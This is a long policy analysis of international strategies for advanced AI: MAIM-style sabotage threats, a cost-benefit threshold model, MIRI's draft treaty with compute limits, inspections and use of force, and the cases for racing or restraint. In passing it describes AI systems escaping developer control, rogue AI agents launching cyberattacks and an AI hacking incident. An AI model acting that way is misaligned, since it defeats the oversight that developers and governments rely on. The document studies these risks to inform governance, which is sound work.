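| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect ruin | Help only if it outweighs the fear of being overtaken |

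Subversion reverses the usual MAIM scenario, in which the state that is behind threatens the leader. Here the leader is frightened enough to stop, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake it. The leader would have good reason to threaten the laggard and would be in a strong position to do so.

All of this assumes that the evidence convinces the builder, who may suspect a rival of inventing a danger to catch up. Evidence from inside the builder's own project would be more persuasive, but the builder controls who sees it. Even after an open disaster, a government accused of losing control could claim that someone had sabotaged its system, and for a time nobody might be able to disprove it. In a RAND exercise, participants acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need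 in shaping the international response was to establish who or what was responsible.

A builder might also accept the evidence and keep building. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Evidence of a shared danger is most likely to stop a builder that does not expect to lose by stopping, so a government that offers to halt its own comparable work is more likely to succeed than one that demands a halt while continuing its own.

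### When a rival is about to win

The incentives are very different if the evidence shows that a rival will soon have a system it can control and use to dominate everyone else. The threatened state then has a reason to act at once, while the builder has confirmation that its project works and is close to succeeding.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, states are more inclined to race when the winner gains more and when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. They are most tempted when they are nearly level. Evidence of an imminent DSA would raise both the expected gain from winning and this confidence, so it could encourage the state it was supposed to restrain to race.

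In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar contrast in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide makes the contest less stable, while adding dangers such as misalignment and misuse could create the conditions for cooperation. Models like these can show how incentives interact, but the results depend on payoffs that the modelers chose, and real leaders may value the outcomes differently.

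An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the pessimistic view further. It argues that in a strict winner-takes-all race, states would see losing their sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the prospect of war would no longer deter them. This argument applies more to the state about to lose than to the state about to win, which can keep its sovereignty by stopping unless it thinks someone else would then finish first. The losing state's desperation would also make its threats more credible, but a desperate state may attack even when a bargain is still possible.

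Timing adds to the problem because, as Mazarr objects, a state that reaches superintelligence before it is hit could prevent the attack. A government that announces it will act only when a rival is close to winning also gives that rival a reason to hide how close it is and to finish as fast as possible.

The two dangers may be hard to tell apart in practice. Rapid intelligence recursion would be a sign both that a project might win and that its developers might lose control of it. The builder will probably believe it is winning. It still matters which danger a government says it is responding to, because the remedies differ. A binding promise to share the system might calm a rival that feared domination, but it would not reassure one that thought the system could not be controlled.

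### A rough threshold

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the evidence of catastrophe would have to be. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if development proceeds.
- *s* is the chance that the threat wins a delay.
- *r* is the share of the risk that the delay removes.
- *w* is the risk of war that the threat adds, beyond the risk that a race would bring anyway.
- *L* is the harm of that war relative to the harm of the catastrophe.

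If the catastrophe counts as 1, the threat prevents an expected harm of *p* × *s* × *r* and adds an expected harm of *w* × *L*. Deterrence is better than letting the race continue when

*p* · *s* · *r* > *w* · *L*.

Suppose that a threat has a 25 percent chance of winning a delay, that the delay would remove 30 percent of the risk, and that the war would be 30 percent as bad as the catastrophe. With these values *p* has to be more than four times *w*. A threat that added one percentage point to the risk of war would be worth making if the chance of catastrophe were above 4 percent. If it added ten points, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 40 percent. All of these numbers are invented, and other choices give very different answers:

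| Case | *s* | *r* | *w* | *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little added risk of war | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Much added risk of war | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 40% |
| The same, but war is only 1% as bad as catastrophe | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.3% |
| A late threat with little added risk of war | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 16% |
| A late threat with much added risk of war | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 160%, which is impossible |

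*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts the median expert forecast of human extinction from AI at around 5 percent. In the surveys it cites, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on a comparable scale, and the paper settles on 15 percent for catastrophe in general. With the first set of values for *s*, *r* and *L*, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe justifies a threat only if the threat adds less than 1.25 percentage points to the risk of war. A 15 percent chance allows 3.75 points, and a 50 percent chance allows 12.5. These figures fit the conditional view that ordinary levels of worry justify only a very safe threat, while strong evidence that one project is about to go wrong could justify a more dangerous one.

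An emergency raises *p*, but it also leaves less time for the builder to comply and for anyone to use the delay, so *s* and *r* may fall. The last two rows halve both *s* and *r*, which quadruples the required chance of catastrophe. If a government waits for overwhelming evidence, its threat might no longer achieve much by the time the evidence justifies making it.

The value of *L* depends on ethics as well as military forecasts. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent may set it close to zero and so accept a large risk of war. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today would set it much higher, because a nuclear war could kill a large share of them.

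The sign of *w* is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and racing both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say they cannot determine which raises it more. If racing raises it more, *w* is negative and deterrence is the better choice at any value of *p*. If the alternative to deterrence is a negotiated pause instead of a race, the added risk of war is probably larger than *w*, and deterrence looks worse.

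The model also leaves out the benefits of AI that a delay would postpone and the danger of a rival's DSA. Including that danger would make the two governments' calculations differ, since one side's loss would be the other's gain. The model also treats *s* and *w* as independent, although the threats most likely to win a delay may also be the ones most likely to start a war.

Perhaps the most serious omission is the effect of a failed threat. Suppose that failure makes the builder hurry, which raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 percent. If the threat has a 75 percent chance of failing, this increase would cancel its whole expected benefit, even with no added risk of war.

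### The timing problem

To deter a rival in an emergency, a government must already have the means to act, know roughly what would trigger a response, and have warned the rival. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by supporters of MAIM, says that states need to "prepare now" and that the United States must make its position on destabilizing rival projects clear. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* gives a more general reason to plan ahead, which is that in earlier upheavals policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for their most challenging forms, and then had to respond in a hurry.

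A government can wait for an emergency to invoke a threat, but it has to start building the capability behind that threat earlier. The preparation may itself alarm rivals. When CNAS proposed only an exercise and an intelligence assessment, a Chinese portal presented it as a proposal for military strikes. Rivals cannot easily distinguish a capability reserved for emergencies from one its owner would use whenever convenient. Covert preparations cause less alarm, but they cannot deter a rival that does not know about them, and describing a covert capability in detail would help the rival defend against it.

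Belief in powerful AI creates a similar problem. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states to start wars, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. The newsletter Import AI (2025), discussing a RAND paper on the subject, concluded that a race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Leaders must understand what AI might do if they are to be deterred in time, but that understanding may make them readier to attack, which puts anyone who briefs policymakers in a difficult position.

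Waiting for better evidence has its own dangers. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate. A state that held a threat in reserve until the evidence was good would keep that threat in place throughout this period.

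The policy could also make the evidence worse. Some of the best information about misbehaving AI comes from the companies that build it. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a hacking incident involving AI agents. If such a report might trigger sabotage or an attack, companies and their governments would have a strong reason not to publish it. This would do the most harm when the danger is catastrophe rather than a rival's dominance, because shared evidence then has the best chance of persuading the builder.

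Some kinds of preparation are less provocative. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for the dangerous period by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. Mazarr goes further and wants the United States and China to promise formally not to preempt each other's AI progress. A government could not sincerely make that promise while holding an emergency threat in reserve. It could add an exception for emergencies, but its rival would want to know who decides when one has begun.

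A government that wanted to keep the option of emergency deterrence could reduce the alarm by explaining its conditions early and privately, and by applying them to its own projects. A rule that neither side may begin intelligence recursion until both can show that it is under control is less menacing than a threat to stop the rival if it gets too close, and it gives the rival something in return for holding back. Both sides would still need to agree on how to check compliance and how to declare an emergency, and together with the rule, these agreements would amount to most of a treaty.

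## The case for a treaty backed by force

Supporters of a treaty would settle these rules before any emergency and use threats only to enforce them. Under MAIM, rivals keep developing AI and sabotage whoever gets too close to dominance. Under a treaty, the countries making the threats would have halted their own development too, so a country that gave in to them would not be letting them get ahead.

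### The 2023 airstrike proposal

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he argued that survival would require stopping large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

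Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added that week, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional weapons and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he wanted the allies to strike even if the target was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He agreed that attacking a country over an agreement it had never signed would be "extraordinary," and offered Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

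Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, compares the force that would back a treaty to law enforcement, which people can predict and therefore avoid. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he would want diplomats to tell it plainly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. He thinks vague warnings are dangerous because many wars have begun when one government failed to foresee what another would fight over.

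This argument for clarity does not depend on whether Yudkowsky is right about AI. If the allies believed that a data center might kill everyone, and would bomb it for that reason, its builder would need to know this even if their fear was mistaken. However, the argument only gives governments a reason to announce such a policy once they hold it, not a reason to adopt it.

### What the draft agreement restricts

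In November 2025, four MIRI researchers drafted a treaty based on the idea, with a commentary on each article. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published a version in its conference proceedings in July 2026. The treaty's premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council and seek to include all other countries. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

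The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved techniques only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

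A technical body could make exceptions for uses it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The treaty would limit computation as a proxy for what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict that before training. The upper limit is deliberately low, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

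The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few hobbyists. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, which makes a large illegal run on undeclared chips impractically slow. But 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. A government that expelled the inspectors from its largest data center could therefore cross the limit in an afternoon, though building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer.

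The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Without these restrictions, the limits on computation would gradually become less effective. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After one year, work that would have taken 16 chips two years would take them eight months. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the factor might be closer to 60 for matching abilities that AI already has, which would cut the same work to 12 days. A research ban would slow this progress, but at the higher rate even a small amount of secret research could undermine the limits.

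### Checking compliance

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Under the draft agreement, governments would require owners to declare their clusters, then compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Many existing chips would be harder to find, since smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

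The timetable looks too optimistic. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities, but an appendix projects that registration of the smallest clusters will continue into the second year. Many countries could therefore break the treaty unintentionally in its first months, which would make deliberate cheating harder to recognize.

Inspectors would monitor declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Training requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model, so slowing the connections between chips could prevent large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

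This system assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, the drafters judged that these models did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that models able to automate AI research would require much more invasive controls on everyday use. AI has advanced considerably since then, so governments would need to revisit that judgment before adopting the draft.

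Research is harder to monitor than hardware. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A few people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might still go undetected.

If someone produced credible evidence of cheating, the Executive Council could order a "challenge inspection," and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether to act alone, much as it would under MAIM. It would start with better information than under MAIM, though, and the veto would be grounds for suspicion.

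### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the draft agreement allows any member to take "protective actions" when credible evidence shows that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. These actions can target members or non-members and include cyber operations, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft presents protective actions as self-defense, a contested reading of international law.

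The article also restrains the attacker. The attacker must state publicly, as soon as security allows, what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate. These commitments would provide the assurances that compellence needs if everyone believed them.

The draft treaty also makes accusations simpler by treating any unauthorized development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Nobody has to infer what the builder intended, which rivals would have to do under MAIM.

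But the safeguards are weakest in the cases where they are most needed. A member can attack before the Executive Council reviews its decision, and the United States and China can each veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate doesn't bind states outside the treaty.

A country that left the treaty would not regain its freedom to build. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered chips, and it would still be subject to Article XII. These terms respond to the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They would make withdrawal less attractive but could also discourage countries from joining. The main incentive to join is that only members could buy AI chips freely or run large clusters of them.

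### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, one of the drafters, had argued earlier in 2025 that MAIM drew its line too late. In an essay for MIRI, he listed seven conditions for successful deterrence and concluded that MAIM fails or may fail most of them.

| Condition | Abecassis's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The unwanted act is impossible without crossing the red line | The line is so close to the danger that there is little margin for error |
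| Others can monitor the red line | Foreign governments would struggle to judge abilities that developers cannot predict themselves |
| The deterring state can communicate the line clearly | The line is imprecise, and projects can approach it gradually |
| The deterring state is believably capable of carrying out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
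| It is believably willing to do so | Doubtful for open attacks, though an escalation ladder could help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the expected gain | Doubtful if the cost is delay and the prize is world dominance |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since leaders may be cautious or may gamble out of fear |

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is its lack of clear red lines that others can monitor. The listed conditions are what deterrence needs to be reliable, so a threat that fails some of them might still make a cautious government hesitate. He accepts this, and notes that a risk-averse leader might hold back from a project that looked worthwhile on average.

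A treaty would make some of the listed conditions easier to meet. Limits on computation are easier to state and check, and chips gathered in declared facilities are easier to disable. A treaty might also reduce the expected gain from racing, because much of that gain comes from beating a rival who might otherwise win. But the willingness condition could become harder to meet. A country that bombed a data center for exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP would be attacking a project that was probably still years from superintelligence, and other countries might not believe that anyone would do it.

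### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed intelligence recursion as a red line. Abecassis replies that this is the last point at which anyone could react. AI that writes software is acceptable, but the step from there to AI that designs its successors may be short. There may also be no clear moment when this step happens, because models take over research gradually.

He considers drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make recursion possible, but finds similar problems. A developer trying to build a better programmer may unintentionally produce a better AI researcher, and a finished model can gain abilities through further training or better software around it. He therefore suggests drawing the line much earlier still, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

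Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. The two sides are closer on this than they appear, since the draft agreement that Abecassis later helped write also allows for "months or a few years." But rivals could not use all of that time. Suppose that recursion took six months, that a rival needed two months to detect it and one more to agree on a response, and that the project became too dangerous to confront a month before it finished. The rival would then have two months to issue a demand, wait for an answer and use force if necessary. Even a slow recursion is hard to deter if nobody can tell when it began.

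Hendrycks and Khoja also defend a somewhat vague red line by pointing out that laws often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely, and still affect how people behave. This shows that deterrence does not require an exact threshold. But courts eventually decide what "reasonable" means, and people generally accept their authority, while no such court exists for AI projects. Vagueness also works best when actors give up little by staying well away from the line. A country loses almost nothing by never attacking an American power grid, but an AI company gains from each step toward automated research, so it has a reason to test how far it can go.

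The best reply from MAIM's proponents is that if inspectors could see inside AI projects, governments could agree on earlier red lines and stop well before recursive self-improvement. This is probably right, but it means accepting much of Abecassis's criticism, because the safer version of MAIM would depend on inspections that do not yet exist.

An early line also has problems. Companies passed 10²⁴ FLOP long ago, so enforcing that limit today would be compellence. A higher limit that nobody had reached would be easier to obey, but would leave less margin for error. Better algorithms also give projects a new way to approach the danger gradually, by improving their models while staying below the limit. On balance, Abecassis has the better argument about what outsiders can see and measure, but an early line works only if governments are willing to defend it before the danger is obvious.

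### What an early line costs

The agreement's drafters admit that it would give up some benefits of AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Existing models and many specialized systems would remain available, so the main loss would be the benefits of more capable general models. That loss could still be very large, because the halt might last for decades. The drafters accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough.

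Everyone would bear these burdens, even if advanced AI would have turned out to be safe. The drafters reply that a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the figure and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent, or expects AI to save many lives in the meantime, might reasonably prefer to halt development at a later point.

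The treaty would also give governments new powers over researchers and computing. The drafters respond that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

The most serious drawback of such a treaty is the use of force against a state that does not believe the danger is real. That state would see foreign governments threatening to bomb a commercial facility over an imaginary risk. If it had nuclear weapons and refused to yield, the allies would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and either way the project might not stop for long. Few governments would need to be threatened if nearly all of them feared superintelligence, but if many did not, the treaty would depend on threats against powerful countries.

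MIRI, which supports a treaty, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect violations without every country joining. Most outsiders would then lack the means to build a superintelligence, and the coalition would seldom have to consider an attack. These controls would work better against North Korea, which in Yudkowsky's example has to steal its chips, than against China, which has a growing chip industry. China's consent therefore matters much more to the treaty than a credible threat against smaller countries.

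### The circularity objection

Governments may need to threaten rivals to obtain the inspections that would make their threats more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency from its rivals. Abecassis calls this circular. The state threatens to respond if a rival crosses a red line, but it needs inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed it, and the threat was supposed to secure those inspections.

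A state could instead threaten something easier to identify, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival admits inspectors. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail. It would also mean deterring by punishment rather than denial, and make it harder to persuade the rival that the threat was purely defensive.

Hendrycks and Khoja would instead start with espionage and rely on fear of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. They add that wary rivals would not agree to a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating.

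This answers the circularity objection if spies can see enough to make the first threats believable. A state does not need complete information to demand a limited inspection, and each inspection could make the next demand better informed. But the process is more likely to start with large data centers, which are hard to hide, than with the automated research inside them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a red line on recursion than against one on concentrated computing power.

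Governments want evidence that others will comply before they accept a treaty's limits, but much of that evidence comes from inspections under the treaty. The draft agreement offers a possible sequence that begins with joint declarations and chip tracking. The United States and China would then tell each other about their data centers and largest training runs, and test verification methods before accepting binding limits. These early steps don't require a threat of attack, but they do require both governments to worry enough about superintelligence to reveal things they would normally keep secret. The drafters concede that the political will for a full halt does not yet exist, but hope there is enough for the first steps.

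## The case against threats: racing ahead, restraint and resilience

A government that cannot get a treaty and does not want to threaten anyone's AI project can instead try to reach superintelligence first, convince its rivals that it would not abuse a lead, or make itself hard to hurt. Supporters of each course think threats would add more danger than they removed.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he fears how a dictatorship would use it. Robotic soldiers and police would obey the dictator without question, and surveillance and lie detection would expose dissenters, so the dictator would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Aschenbrenner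 wants to preserve a world in which people can still find and correct their mistakes, and he does not claim to know which values are right.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems. It could also move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country only two months ahead would have no time to spare. With a secure lead, the United States and its allies could set safety rules for everyone else, much as they offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on nuclear weapons.

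He thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful" because a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up. Each side would therefore be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission soon took up the goal. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, and the top one, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover." The program would use contracts with AI companies, though the commission left the details to the executive branch. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title,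 and *Please don't win the AI race* quotes President Trump declaring that "America is going to win it."

American policy has followed Aschenbrenner's goal more closely than his plan. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes the current US strategy as "a wartime footing," with huge investment in AI and export controls that are losing their effect. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that most of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have failed or gone into reverse. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security, for example, but it has loosened export controls. He warns that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models from poorly protected American companies, which would leave the United States without the lead that his safety argument depends on.

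### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing argument as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Each of two players does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs three times. The numbers show what one state receives, and higher is better:

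| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the racers' view, a state whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, so both states race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

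Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They argue that alignment research would leave much of the danger in place, since someone could use aligned AI maliciously and a frightened rival could still start a war. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and agreements, which governments can speed up only so much. A race also leaves less time for safety research, because developers who move twice as fast have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system also do little good if the developer feels unable to stop. Even with the lower value, racing is still the better choice for each state whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than before the change.

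Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may be smaller or less decisive than racers expect. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way, but a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race.

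The last revision does change the game, by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The reason is that states that cooperate could share safety research, agree on standards and reduce the risk of war. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other won't, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 5*q* from holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better when *q* is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers only to put the outcomes in order, so this threshold is just an illustration. But their case does depend heavily on the benefits of cooperation, because without the last revision, even complete trust in the rival would only make the two choices equal.

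They set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen their case. In the last version, if a mutual race were worth −1 instead of 1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. In July 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released many leading models for anyone to use. That view is harder to defend now that an American president has announced a race, but the announcement is also the kind of act that they warn can convince other countries to race.

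### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing imply that racing is extremely dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

If an American superintelligence would take away China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

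- China might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States has no Chinese race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress, which would be very difficult for such a large project.
- China might expect to win, but only in a contest so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Stealing the American research could also calm China by letting it keep up, but the United States would then have no lead. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan because the same comfortable lead that gives a country time for safety work also gives its rival the most reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues, citing Katzke and Futerman, add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

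A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that gaining an advantage over every other army and AI system would probably require AI to improve very rapidly, leaving little time to develop new ways to control it. If the country did keep control, a few people in a company or a security agency would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose the democracy it was racing to protect even if it beat China.

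Katzke and Futerman also describe the choice as a trust dilemma, with a larger reward for restraint. Two states that hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. By the same calculation as before, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so they think verification doesn't have to be close to perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, since it would need the very largest data centers. That is doubtful because companies use their largest data centers to train general-purpose models for ordinary customers, and the same work may lead toward superintelligence.

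One of their own examples shows how a government could rationally race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. It would stop if inspections cut China's chance to 5 percent, or if racing raised the risk of an equally bad war by more than ten percentage points.

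Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need military enforcement. Once leaders understood the danger, they write, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough." But then states would hold back partly because they expected to be attacked otherwise. Their alternative to racing therefore still relies on some of the same fear as MAIM, though it doesn't require anyone to make an explicit threat.

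### What racers can answer

Katzke and Futerman ask why the United States should race against a country that has not noticed what there is to win. Aschenbrenner answers that China will notice eventually and has a clear path to catching up, so the United States should build its lead before then. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts a related argument against a moratorium from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Shortly after public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path toward it, with more than $53 billion of investment. This suggests that an American halt would not by itself lead China to halt, though one company's plans do not prove that Beijing is racing.

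Advocates of racing can also answer, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, that fear of nuclear retaliation might keep China from attacking. But then racing depends on threats too, because the racing state has to deter sabotage of its own project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state committed to racing has reason to slow its competitors as well as speed up its own work.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* partly supports the idea that a lead can improve safety, since in its model a state that is well ahead can find it rational to pause. However, the leader would have to be willing to give up some of its lead. In a RAND exercise on how the US government might respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People who are convinced that a lead is worth having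 may therefore be especially reluctant to pause.

### Mutual restraint

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reject MAIM but do not endorse an all-out race. Mazarr restated their objections in 2026, arguing that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argued that neither would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, and that each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia."

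Rehman and colleagues also object that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still steer a state toward safer methods. This is a good reply because it gives the state a more attractive option than stopping. In the earlier illustration, success was worth 100 and a wrecked project −5. If rivals would tolerate slower research under human supervision, and this was worth 60 to the state, gambling on full automation would make sense only if the project had more than a 62 percent chance of surviving. To deter the gamble, sabotage would then need to work only about 38 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent. But the slower method is worth that much only if rivals use it too. A state that expected rivals to overtake it would see little difference between slowing down and stopping.

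Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is based on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Because discoveries would need testing and products would need factories, he expects no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He thinks the more likely danger is a growing series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing serious harm without anyone telling it to. Threatening another country's data centers would do little to prevent these.

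His strategy has four elements:

- The United States and China would promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.
- The United States would gather better intelligence on foreign AI programs and on early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind and feel driven to desperate measures.
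- It would make its AI industry, and society as a whole, better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

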